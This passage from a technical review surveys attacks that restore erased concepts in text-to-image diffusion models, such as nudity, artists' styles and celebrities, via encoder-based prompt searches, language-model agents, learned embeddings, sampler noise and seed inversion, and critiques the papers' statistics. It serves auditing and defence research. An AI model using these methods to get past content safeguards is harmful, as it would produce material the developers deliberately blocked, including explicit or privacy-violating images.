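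For an audit, the greater practical problem is computing time. At 26 minutes each, the 142 nudity prompts take about 62 hours on one graphics card, and each search starts from scratch. In *ReLAPSe*, Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026) criticise UnlearnDiffAtk for both reasons and add that its prompts transfer poorly. (They also place P4D among the methods that get no feedback from the image model, which seems inconsistent with its use of a loss computed from the erased model's own predictions.) Their method also uses the diffusion classifier's error, but as a reward for training a language model. The language model proposes prompts, the erased model tries to predict the noise in a picture of the concept, and the reward is higher the further the prompt lowers the error below that of an empty prompt. Once trained, the language model can write prompts for many pictures. The method needs the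 erased model's prediction errors but not its gradients.

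## Finding prompts without access to the erased model's weights

An attacker without the erased model's weights can't use its gradients, but often still has the text encoder. Two attacks from 2023, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, search for prompts using only the encoder, without running the image model. Attacks from 2026 use language models to write prompts or whole test programs and improve them based on the resulting images.

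### A concept as a direction between embeddings

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, start from pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept. For Van Gogh's style, ChatGPT wrote descriptions of landscapes, and the team paired each one with a copy that ended in "with Van Gogh style". The text encoder $f$ turns every prompt into an embedding, and the average difference over the $N$ pairs represents the concept:

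$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(P_i^{c}) - f(P_i^{\neg c})\bigr)$$

Here $P_i^{c}$ is the prompt with the concept and $P_i^{\neg c}$ the prompt without it. The attack adds a multiple $\eta$ of this vector to the embedding of some starting prompt $P$. It then looks for a sequence of $K$ tokens from the vocabulary $S$ whose embedding is as close as possible to that point:

$$\min_{\hat P \in S^K} \lVert f(\hat P) - (f(P) + \eta\,\hat c)\rVert^2$$

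Suppose each embedding has only two components, with invented values. "Wheat field" is at (3, 1) and moves to (4, 5) when the prompt adds Van Gogh's style. "Harbour" moves from (1, 2) to (0, 5), and "village street" from (5, 1) to (5, 3). The differences are (1, 4), (−1, 3) and (0, 2), and their average is (0, 3). The changes in the first component varied with the scene and cancelled out, but the second component rose in every pair, so its average change remains. If the starting prompt "bridge over a river" is at (2, 1) and $\eta = 1$, the search target is (2, 4).

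A genetic algorithm searches for prompts. It keeps a population of candidates, discards those far from the target point, and makes new ones by joining parts of two good candidates or swapping tokens at random.

| Candidate | Embedding | Squared distance from (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| bridge, watercolour | (2, 2) | 4.00 |
| river, swirling strokes | (3, 3.5) | 1.25 |
| bridge, thick paint | (1.5, 3) | 1.25 |
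| bridge, swirling strokes | (2.2, 3.8) | 0.08 |

The last candidate combines halves of the two above it and is much closer to the target than either. Real searches rarely produce such a readable prompt. The distance depends only on the encoder, so the attacker can't tell whether the erased model will draw a Van Gogh until they try the finished prompt.

### What Ring-A-Bell recovered

Hsu and colleagues tested the attack on 95 I2P prompts for nudity, with one image per prompt and NudeNet as the detector. The table gives success rates in per cent for prompts of 16 tokens. In the last column, a prompt counts as a success if any of three searches with different settings worked.

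| Model | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Any of three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.63 | 93.68 | 97.89 |
| ESD | 12.63 | 35.79 | 55.79 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.89 | 68.42 | 94.74 |
| Concept ablation | 58.95 | 89.47 | 96.84 |
| Negative prompt | 4.21 | 34.74 | 49.47 |
| SLD-Max | 2.11 | 42.11 | 57.89 |

The attack raised the original model's nudity rate from 53% to 94%, even though nothing had been erased from that model. Many I2P prompts only hint at nudity, and adding the concept vector makes them explicit. Part of the increase in the table's other rows therefore comes from more explicit prompts rather than weak erasure. ESD produced nudity 24% as often as the original model on plain prompts and 38% as often on Ring-A-Bell's prompts, a fairly modest loss of protection. For SLD-Max, this ratio rose from 4% to 45%. Concept ablation had not removed nudity in the first place, as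 Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, so its rate of 89.47% is almost no evidence about the attack.

The results also depend on the search algorithm. When the team replaced the genetic algorithm with PEZ, the rate against ESD fell from 35.79% to 11.58%, while the rate against negative prompts rose from 34.74% to 56.84%. Longer prompts did not raise the rate against ESD, which fell to 20% at the encoder's full length of 77 tokens. The paper shows example images of recovered cars and Van Gogh's style but gives no rates for them.

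Hsu and colleagues claim an advantage for Ring-A-Bell over P4D, which had access to the weights. Under their strict rule for what counts as nudity, Ring-A-Bell succeeded against ESD on 35.79% of prompts and P4D on 21.05%. Under P4D's looser rule, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 55.79% and P4D on 66.31%. The comparison can't establish which attack is stronger, because its row labels contradict the accompanying text and Ring-A-Bell's figures under the looser rule are identical to its pooled results in the table above.

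### Why a shared encoder lets prompts transfer

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *MMA-Diffusion*, also attack through the text encoder, but they use its gradients. Their search takes a target prompt and looks for a different string of tokens with a similar embedding. According to the supplement to the published version, *MMA-Diffusion* (2024), it starts from random letters. At each position, the gradient ranks the available tokens by their likely effect, and the search keeps a shortlist from which it builds new candidates. The gradient passes through the encoder only, so the attacker needs no image model. (The attack has a second part that perturbs input images to get them past safety checkers, which has no bearing on erasure.)

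ESD, UCE and MACE leave the text encoder $f$ unchanged. An image from any of these models depends on the prompt $p$ only through $f(p)$, so an attacker can prepare one set of prompts for every model that uses this encoder.

A shared encoder does not guarantee that the prompts work. If a new prompt had exactly the same embedding as "a painting in the style of Van Gogh", it could get past a filter that looks for forbidden words, but the edited U-Net would treat it exactly like that phrase and suppress the style. To restore the concept, the prompt needs an embedding that the edit missed. Ring-A-Bell's added vector may help here, since it can push the target embedding beyond those of ordinary prompts about the concept.

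This would explain why transfer varies so much between erasure methods. Mansi and colleagues erased ten artistic styles, one at a time, from models based on SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, and then ran MMA-Diffusion against them. The attack recovered the style in 58.3% of attempts when ESD was the erasure method and in 1.1% when UCE was.

Commercial services also resist transferred prompts for other reasons. In the Ring-A-Bell tests, the team had to change an average of 37 tokens per prompt before Midjourney produced nudity, and 45 for DALL·E 2, but only about one for a hosted SDXL. Some of these services block forbidden words or check the finished image, so the numbers measure the whole system and not just the image model.

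### When the defence changes the encoder

If the developer edits the encoder, it may give a different embedding to a prompt prepared with the public copy. In the example above, suppose the edited encoder puts "bridge, swirling strokes" at (2.1, 1.2), close to the plain bridge. The attack then fails because the U-Net draws a plain bridge.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, defend a model by training the encoder against a discriminator, a small network trained to distinguish prompts that contain the concept from matching prompts that don't, until the two kinds of embedding look alike. Another loss term keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts near their original positions. Training takes seconds and leaves the image model unchanged. Farashah and colleagues report that their defense resists both black-box and white-box attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 better than the methods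 they compared it with.

The untouched image model is also the weak point, because it would still draw a Van Gogh bridge if it received (2, 4). An attacker who obtains the edited encoder can compute the target point with the public encoder, then search for tokens that the edited one maps there. Only experiments can show whether such tokens exist, and replaying old prompts doesn't test this. If the weights are downloadable, it is even simpler to put the public encoder back, which restores the original model because nothing else has changed. Editing the encoder alone therefore makes much more sense for a hosted service than for an open release.

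### Searching in ordinary language

Prompts from encoder searches tend to be gibberish, which a service can detect. BEAP, an attack that *Erased but Exploitable* introduced in May 2026, uses a language model to write readable prompts instead. The attacker knows which concept the developer erased, but can only submit prompts and see the resulting images.

1. The language model receives an initial prompt and a list of words related to the concept. The list comes from a vector like Ring-A-Bell's $\hat c$, computed with a separate public encoder and compared with a dictionary of common English words.
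2. It writes ten paraphrases, and the erased model draws an image from each.
3. Three scoring models rate every image for presence of the concept, agreement with the initial prompt, and visual quality.
4. The language model sees three of the prompts with their scores and writes ten more. The search stops when an image passes all three thresholds, or after ten rounds and 100 images.

The main test used the 200 I2P prompts most likely to produce nudity. OpenNSFW2, a detector not used in the scoring, classified the results. SPM and Receler are erasure methods that add small modules to the network. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the last column, success also requires good image quality and agreement with the initial prompt.

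| Erased model | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | BEAP | BEAP, all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6 | 32 | 60 | 99 | 28 |
| ESD | 46 | 55 | 61 | 95 | 69 |
| MACE | 12 | 2 | 22 | 97 | 42 |
| SPM | 46 | 60 | 68 | 99 | 72 |
| Receler | 26 | 61 | 70 | 99 | 55 |

BEAP averaged 97.8%, compared with 56.2% for the white-box UnlearnDiffAtk. Ring-A-Bell never satisfied all the criteria on any of the five models. The list of related words contributed little, since BEAP averaged 94.6% without it.

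These numbers somewhat overstate BEAP's effectiveness. The same detector flagged only 50% of the unedited model's images, so ESD and SPM, at 46%, had erased almost nothing by this measure. The definition of success matters even more. On UCE, successful searches took 3.2 rounds on average, although only 28% of searches met all the criteria. That suggests a search counted as a success as soon as any of its images triggered OpenNSFW2. BEAP drew about 32 images per prompt on average, whereas the no-attack column gives the detection rate for single images. If every image from MACE had an independent 12% chance of showing nudity, 32 images would include at least one hit 98% of the time. Some prompts are surely harder than others, so repeated sampling would succeed less often than that, but the comparison still needs a control that draws the same number of images from the original prompts.

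A smaller test with golf balls is more convincing. Receler drew no golf balls at all from 50 prompts that asked for one. BEAP recovered them in 92% of cases and Ring-A-Bell in 8%, with a classifier that the search had not used. (UCE still drew golf balls for 88% of the prompts without any attack, so its 100% under BEAP is uninformative.)

BEAP's prompts are also harder to filter. A gibberish detector flagged all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts and 26% of BEAP's, compared with 51% of the original I2P prompts. Rejecting every flagged prompt would stop Ring-A-Bell, but it would also block about half of the human-written prompts.

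### Agents that design the tests

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) introduces STACE, which automates the work of an auditor by giving several language models different roles. One uses summaries of published research to propose a way to make the erased model produce the concept. A critic judges whether the idea is new, feasible and detailed enough, and the proposer revises it. Another model writes and runs the code, and fixes it when it fails. An evaluator then inspects the images, and a summary of the results goes into the next round.

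Xue and colleagues call each proposed strategy a hypothesis. A standard run tests ten hypotheses with ten images each. A hypothesis succeeds if the evaluator finds the concept in at least one of its ten images. To compare the method with other attacks, the team counts the share of all 100 images that show the concept. On ESD models, 68% of hypotheses succeeded, but 51.1% of images showed the concept.

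STACE is not a black-box attack. The user hands it the model's weights, and its code can interfere with sampling as well as write prompts. The baselines varied in what they tried:

- GPT-5, asked directly for adversarial prompts, recovered the concept in 12.6% of images.
- Indirect descriptions of the concept, written by a language model, reached 37.5%.
- A fixed set of tests designed by experts reached 40.8%.
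- JailFuzzer, in which language-model agents mutate prompts, reached 42.3%.
- Ring-A-Bell has a printed average of 45.9%.

Xue and colleagues report that STACE found 4.3% more failures than the strongest baseline, Ring-A-Bell, but the printed averages differ by 5.2 percentage points. Ring-A-Bell's ten individual results actually average 48.9%, which means it found 489 failures in 1,000 images and STACE found 511. That gap of 22 images could easily be due to chance. The 4.3% figure probably comes from dividing 22 by 511.

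The better method varied by concept. STACE did far better on Van Gogh (90% of images against Ring-A-Bell's 56%), Mickey Mouse (20% against 1%) and Superman (17% against 2%), while Ring-A-Bell was well ahead on dogs, nudity and violence. The two kinds of search seem to find different weaknesses, so an auditor would learn more from running both than from choosing the one with the higher average.

For the comparison, Xue and colleagues used lightly erased models, trained with ESD for 200 epochs. After 500 epochs, the share of successful hypotheses fell from 68% to 39%. The share was 57% for UCE and 34% for MACE, and STACE found no way to recover Superman from either. It is uncertain how much the critic contributes, since 63% of hypotheses succeeded without it, 68% with two rounds of criticism, and 62% with three.

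### Cost and reach

In September 2026 Mansi and colleagues timed three of these attacks on A100 graphics cards and ran them against six erasure methods. The success rates below, in per cent, are unweighted averages of their results for artistic styles, unsafe content and celebrities. SDXL-Turbo is a larger model with two text encoders.

| Attack | What the search uses | Minutes | SD-Turbo | SDXL-Turbo |
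|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Text encoder | 0.07 | 16 | 17 |
| MMA-Diffusion | Text encoder and its gradients | 40 | 21 | 23 |
| P4D | Original and erased models, with gradients | 114 | 22 | not run |

P4D took about 1,600 times as long as Ring-A-Bell for a success rate six percentage points higher. Its code works only with a single text encoder, so it could not run on SDXL-Turbo. This is a limit of the implementation, not the method, but it shows how closely a white-box attack can depend on one architecture.

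The time for Ring-A-Bell, about four seconds, is suspiciously short, because the search that Hsu and colleagues describe may encode several hundred thousand candidate prompts. It is also unclear from the timing table whether the minutes are for one prompt or a whole set. Ring-A-Bell certainly needs much less computation, since it never runs the U-Net, but there is little reason to trust the exact ratio.

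BEAP runs the image model but doesn't use its gradients. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports generation times of 2.2 seconds per image for ESD and 3.8 for MACE on an A100. At those speeds, BEAP's 32 images take one to two minutes, plus time for the language model and scoring. UnlearnDiffAtk needed at least 26 minutes per prompt in its own team's tests. STACE costs about 19 cents in language-model fees per successful hypothesis.

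On a hosted service, the number of queries may matter more than computing time. BEAP assumes that the service will allow up to 100 attempts at the same forbidden content and return every image. An attacker using Ring-A-Bell can search offline and submit only the finished prompt, but a gibberish filter catches that kind of prompt.

A developer auditing a model faces neither restriction, and has good reason to use several attacks. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure* relies on Ring-A-Bell, a fast and familiar choice, to test adversarial prompts. But when Mansi and colleagues tested 18 combinations of erasure method and content category on SD-Turbo, Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D each had the highest success rate in six. Against MACE, for example, P4D recovered artistic styles in 50.2% of attempts and Ring-A-Bell in 6.7%, but Ring-A-Bell did better on celebrities, with 15.0% to P4D's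 10.4%.

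## Learned embeddings and recovery without text

Nearly all the attacks described so far produce a prompt that someone could type. Others use a learned vector that doesn't correspond to any word, or choose the noise from which the model generates the image. Hosted services normally don't accept either as input, so these methods are mostly useful for testing whether erasure removes a concept or only blocks the usual ways of asking for it.

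### A new word for an erased concept

Textual Inversion teaches an image generator a new word from a few pictures, such as photos of the user's dog. It adds one vector $v$ to the text encoder's table of token embeddings. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $v$ by gradient descent to minimise the same noise-prediction loss that UnlearnDiffAtk uses. Unlike UnlearnDiffAtk, it isn't limited to existing tokens, so $v$ can take any value.

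In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Minh Pham and four colleagues applied this procedure to erased models, using pictures of the target concept. They called the attack Concept Inversion, which later papers abbreviate as CCE.

In the earlier two-number example, UCE changed a matrix from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.3), so the target phrase at (1, 0) gave 0.2 instead of 0.8. Gradient descent that starts from (1, 0) and aims for an output of 0.8 ends near (1.9, 1.4), even if no real word has that embedding. The output there is 0.2 × 1.9 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.8.

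Pham and colleagues assume that the attacker has the erased model's weights, knows which erasure method the developer used, and can find example pictures with an image search. They do not allow the attacker to train the model further, which would trivially restore the concept.

The team attacked all seven methods that, to its knowledge, had been published for Stable Diffusion by September 2023. Six are mentioned above: ESD, UCE, concept ablation, Forget-Me-Not, negative prompts and SLD. The seventh, Selective Amnesia, trains the model to produce substitute images for the target prompt, such as clowns in place of a celebrity, and penalises changes to weights that matter for other content.

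Ordinary Textual Inversion could not get past negative prompts or SLD. For these two defenses, the team trained the new word's embedding so that the guided prediction with the defense on matched the guided prediction for the concept with the defense off.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target, in per cent. The object figures are averages over ten classes, and the celebrity figures are averages over Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie.

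| Model | Objects, plain name | Objects, learned word | Celebrities, plain name | Celebrities, learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9 | – | 90.9 | – |
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Concept ablation | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
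| SLD-Medium | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

Pham and colleagues' object results do not support their conclusion that their attack can fully circumvent all seven methods. Against Forget-Me-Not, the learned word brought back parachutes in 93.4% of images but churches and English springer spaniels in none. Against Selective Amnesia, it brought back chain saws in only 2%. In discussing the failed attempts, they say that models that resist the attack may also produce poor images for unrelated prompts. They found SLD-Max the hardest method to circumvent, but that setting can completely change what an image shows.

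For artists' styles, the team asked 50 people to rate on a five-point scale how well an image matched reference pictures by the artist. The average rating rose from 1.31 for the plain name to 3.7 for the learned word, higher than for the original model's images. The classifier recognised a church in 87.4% of ESD's images with the learned word, compared with 79.6% of the original model's. Fitting the word to real pictures therefore improves the depiction of the concept as well as undoing the erasure.

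A later test found much less recovery. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, counted an image as Van Gogh's only if a classifier ranked him first among 129 style classes. By that standard, Concept Inversion recovered the style from ESD in 8% of attempts, from concept ablation in 14% and from MACE in 26%. It succeeded in only 60% of attempts on the original model, so the attack or the classifier often failed even when nothing had been erased.

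### Erasure as an input filter

Pham and colleagues infer that the seven methods behave like input filters. The model can still draw the concept, but the concept's name no longer makes it do so. Their best evidence is that a word vector learned on an erased model also made the original Stable Diffusion draw Van Gogh's style, which suggests that the edit did not change how the model responds to that part of the embedding space. The learned words also worked in prompts that placed the concept in new scenes, about as well as in the original model.

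This inference could be wrong, because Textual Inversion was designed to teach models things they had never seen, so the attack might be teaching the erased model the concept again. Pham and colleagues ran two controls to test this. In the first, they learned words for four film characters in the original Stable Diffusion. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in its training data, while Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 appear rarely or not at all. In the second, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with every digit and one without zeros, and tried to learn a word for zero in each. In both experiments, Textual Inversion did much worse when the concept was rare or absent in the training data.

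These controls count against the idea that one vector can convey anything. But they rely on example pictures rather than success rates, and "much worse" results could still include partial success. The controls are also more convincing for some concepts than others. A face the model has never learned may be very hard to describe with one vector, but a painting style might be assembled from brushwork and colours the model knows from other artists.

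### Avoidance or removal

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025; not the team behind MACE) describe two ways erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, which builds on the idea of a filter, erasure interferes with how the prompt steers the model, but the model can still draw the concept. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but images of it have become unlikely under any input, so the model produces something similar instead.

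In the notation of the first section, avoidance changes the noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$ for certain prompts $c$, while removal lowers $P_\theta(x)$ itself. ESD is derived to achieve removal, but its loss trains only the prediction for one prompt, so one would expect avoidance.

An unrelated picture in response to the concept's name can't distinguish the accounts. A diffusion model given random letters also draws something coherent. Lu and colleagues therefore tried to bring back ten objects and three painting styles in several other ways. Besides ESD and UCE, they tested four methods that are new here:

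- Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the noise in images of the concept badly.
- The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that would restore the concept and removes them with a closed-form edit.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then trains the model against them.

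The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised concepts that erasure should have left intact.

| Erased model | Plain name | Textual Inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
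| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

Lu and colleagues regard UCE and both forms of ESD as avoidance. With these methods, the erased concept returned under every kind of test. Gradient ascent comes closest to removal. But the methods that resist best also do the most damage to unrelated images. The classifier recognised barely half of those from gradient ascent and STEREO, so these methods may seem thorough partly because they make the model worse at generating images in general.

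RECE held up well against UnlearnDiffAtk, which recovered the concept in only 7.2% of images, but a freely learned word did so in 58.2%.

### Visual context, noise and a classifier

For the completion columns, the original model starts an image of the concept and stops after 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finishes it. When the original model ran for ten steps, STEREO completed the concept in 21.2% of images, although it had resisted both optimised inputs well. This test is demanding because the original model has already laid out the picture and the erased model only has to continue it.

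Inpainting also supplies context, because the erased model is given a picture of the concept with part of it masked and fills the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69% of the results across all seven methods, compared with 77.7% for the original model. These figures mean very little, because the classifier scored the whole image, and masking the middle of a church leaves its surroundings visible.

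CLIP scores for the filled area alone are more useful. They were 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model, which had resisted learned words, scored 25.9 and still produced a recognisable *Starry Night*. ESD-u scored 23.9, below even gradient ascent at 24.8, which fits poorly with classing it as an avoiding method.

The noise test uses the concept's plain name and no optimisation. After each denoising step, the sampler adds more random noise than usual, which can move the image off the path the erased model would otherwise follow. Lu and colleagues ran the test several times at different noise levels and kept the image with the highest CLIP score for the concept, so the high rates in the table partly reflect the extra attempts.

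A simpler comparison in their appendix is more worrying for developers. With the sampler they had used, which adds no noise after the start, the erased models almost never produced the concept. With DDPM, a standard sampler that adds noise at each step, the classifier recognised the concept in 13% of ESD-u's images, 17% of UCE's and 20% of ESD-x's. Anyone who runs the model can switch samplers, and many would do so without intending an attack.

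The published version of the paper adds classifier guidance. Lu and colleagues train a small classifier to detect the concept in a partly noised latent. At each denoising step, they shift the latent slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident that the concept is present. They report that this exposed traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other tests.

Paper Notes' unofficial summary of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* lists recovery rates of 45.6% for UCE, 47.8% for ESD-x, 33.3% for RECE, 30.2% for the task vector, 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for gradient ascent. Adding extra noise raises the rate to 75.6% for UCE and 20.3% for STEREO. The summary's figures for the other tests match the paper's, but these classifier results are secondhand and need checking.

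Classifier guidance also gives less direct evidence about the erased model than the noise test does. The classifier has learned from pictures what the concept looks like, and it passes this information to the sampler at every step. The model must still produce a convincing image, but it doesn't have to find the concept by itself.

Lu and colleagues also examined what models generate in place of the concept as erasure gets stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent substitute, while ESD produced varied images. This is expected under the two accounts, because a prompt that still guides the model should keep leading to the same neighbouring concept. They acknowledge that an avoiding method can also produce a consistent substitute, so this pattern alone can't classify a method.

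### Recovering a picture from its starting noise

A sampler that adds no noise along the way turns a given starting latent, or seed, into the same image every time. Diffusion inversion runs this calculation backwards from a picture to a seed. In the notation of Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, one denoising step is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\;x_t - \gamma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

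where $\alpha_t$ and $\gamma_t$ are known numbers for each step. Going backwards means solving for $x_t$, but the noise prediction on the right depends on $x_t$ too. The simplest method uses the prediction at $x_{t-1}$ instead, which is nearly the same if the steps are small.

For example, suppose the square root is 1, $\gamma_t$ is 0.5, and the network predicts $0.4x$. A latent of 2 then becomes 2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6. To go back from 1.6, the simple method computes 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.92, which is slightly too low. Repeating the calculation with the network's prediction for 1.92 gives 1.984, and repeating it again gives 1.997. The simple method's small errors build up over fifty steps, so better methods refine each step.

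Rusanovsky and colleagues tested models from nine erasure methods and six target concepts, including Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. They used a refining method called Renoise to invert pictures of the target concept into seeds, fed the seeds back to the same erased model, and compared the output with the original pictures. Across whole sets of pictures, the match was 25 decibels or better on a standard scale for image error. That is a typical error of at most 6% of the full brightness range, so the pictures were clearly recognisable.

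This procedure still gave the erased model a caption for each picture during inversion, so text may have contributed to the result. *TINA* (2026) instead uses an empty prompt, both when searching for the seed and when generating the picture again. The paper finds that standard inversion is not accurate enough for this and replaces it with an optimisation. Its successor, *TINA+* (2026), criticises P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell for testing only recovery through text.

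Xiang and colleagues, who also developed TINA+, tested it on Van Gogh's style with the 129-class classifier. Success rates are in per cent.

| Model | Plain prompt | Concept Inversion | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 60 | 76 |
| ESD | 2 | 8 | 60 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10 | 18 | 70 |
| Concept ablation | 12 | 14 | 72 |
| MACE | 4 | 26 | 72 |
| SPM | 42 | 36 | 74 |

By this measure, erased models lose most of their protection when the prompt is empty. This is expected of methods that edit the response to particular prompts. If an edit leaves the prediction for the empty prompt almost unchanged, the erased and original models behave nearly identically when given that prompt, and should reproduce a picture about equally well.

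### Would inversion reproduce any picture?

Inversion is a poor way to obtain new images because the attacker must already have the target picture. A more serious objection is that a seed may exist for practically every picture, including pictures of things the model never learned to draw. The calculation in the one-number example works for any network whose predictions change gradually enough, whether or not the network has learned anything about the picture.

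Rusanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that an erased model should have no seed that is both likely and able to produce a good picture of the concept, so they also measure how likely the seeds are. Samplers draw each of the seed's $d$ numbers from a standard normal distribution, which gives

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, $d$ is 16,384. The team computed this quantity for seeds of pictures showing the concept and for seeds of ordinary COCO photographs. It then measured each set's distance from the values for fresh random noise, and divided the concept's distance by COCO's. The ratio would be high if erasure had pushed the concept into unlikely seeds. The paper's invented example of good erasure has a ratio of 43.

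The highest ratio in the experiments was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. Some ratios were below 1, and many erased models had about the same ratio as the original model. The comparison with the original is the more informative control because it shows that many edits barely changed how likely the concept's seeds were.

The ratio only partly addresses the objection, though. A ratio near 1 means that the concept's seeds are about as unusual as those of COCO photographs, but both sets could still differ from the noise that a sampler draws. In the paper's plotted example, a model with nudity erased, both sets of values do differ from those of fresh noise.

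The likelihood is also a weak test, because it depends only on the seed's length. For fresh noise, $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is close to 16,384. A latent in which every number equals 1 has a squared length of exactly 16,384, so it would count as typical, although no sampler would draw it. A seed could likewise hold a faint outline of the target picture and still pass.

The quality of the copies also does not track what the models had supposedly forgotten. Van Gogh paintings and churches came out worse than parachutes, which Rusanovsky and colleagues attribute to brushstrokes and bricks being harder to reproduce than smooth areas. This difference would be expected if inversion worked on pictures in general.

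They also started from ten unrelated images and reached distinct seeds that all reproduced the same target picture, with small differences in texture and sharpness. They take this as a sign that fully erasing a concept may be intractable. It could equally mean that inversion is flexible enough to find a seed for any picture.

The same doubt applies to the TINA+ results. Its success rate on the original model is 76%, the same as with a plain prompt. If the original model had drawn the target pictures, a method that copied them would also score 76%. However, inversion recovered nothing from a model protected by VisualErase, which also trains the prediction for the empty prompt, so it does not succeed automatically.

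The strongest control would use pictures that the original model could not have learned, as Pham and colleagues did with words. If those pictures had equally typical seeds and were recovered equally well, a successful inversion would be almost no evidence of memory. COCO photographs wouldn't work as this control because Stable Diffusion can draw everyday scenes.

*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) nevertheless bases a classification on inversion. It defines forgetting as short-term if inversion recovers the picture and long-term if the latents drift away from those of the original model. While the objection remains unanswered, the short-term label mainly shows that an edit left the denoising process intact for that picture. Learned words are better evidence that a concept remains, since one vector has to work for many new images. The noise test is better still, since it supplies no picture.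 Weng, Liao and colleagues (2026) propose in *M-ErasureBench* an evaluation that covers several kinds of input, which is more useful if it also separates these kinds of evidence.

### Finding out what was erased

All these attacks require the attacker to know the target concept, but a developer may keep it secret. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edited weights can reveal the concept. Its method, TRACER, needs the original model's weights, the erased model's weights, and a list of words that includes the erased concepts. It doesn't require knowledge of the erasure method or the number of erased concepts, and it generates no images.

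1. TRACER subtracts the original weights from the edited ones and keeps every matrix that changed.
2. For each difference $\Delta W$, it computes $\Delta W^T \Delta W$, which shows which input directions the edit affects. It combines these results across matrices that receive the same kind of input.
3. It runs every word on the list through the text encoder, and through the image network where necessary, to see what input the changed matrices would receive. It then plays down whatever many words have in common.
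4. It picks the word that accounts for most of the change, then the word that accounts for most of what remains, and stops when the best remaining candidate no longer stands out clearly from the rest.

The two-number UCE example shows why this works. The edit changed the matrix by (−0.6, 0), so it affects only the first component of an embedding. The target phrase at (1, 0) accounts for all of the change, the preserved word at (0, 1) for none, and an embedding at (1, 2) for a fifth. Because UCE changed the matrix along the target phrase's embedding, the edited weights contain a record of the phrase.

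Deng and colleagues count a success only if TRACER returns exactly the erased concepts. It identified single erased objects every time, for twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for others on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. For UCE, it succeeded every time even when the developer had erased twenty objects at once. Its lowest success rate on an image model was 94%, in cases such as ESD with five erased objects.

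A more obvious approach is to compare the two models' images for every word. Even when given the number of concepts to look for, this method found the right object in 82% of cases when ESD had erased one, but only 16% of the objects when it had erased five, partly because erasure also changes images of related concepts. TRACER found all the erased objects in seconds.

The near-perfect scores warrant some caution because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For ESD with five erased objects, exact recovery is 94% in the main results but 100% in a later comparison of TRACER's components. For SPEED, another erasure method, TRACER correctly estimated that five concepts had been erased in 92% of cases but reportedly recovered the exact set in 100%, which is impossible if both figures come from the same models. The tables may use different samples of models. The main tests also cover distinct objects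 whose names are on the list, which is easier than finding one person among many similar names.

Such a trace doesn't show that the erased model can still draw the concept, because even a perfect edit would change some weights, and the pattern of change could point to its target. An attacker also gets no new pictures from TRACER, since it requires the original model, but can use it to learn what the developer wanted to hide. Deng and colleagues give the example of people whose likenesses a developer removed for privacy. The original model may be able to draw thousands of people, and comparing the weights could reveal which few the developer chose to protect. An attacker could then focus on those people, using either model.

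## How attack success is measured

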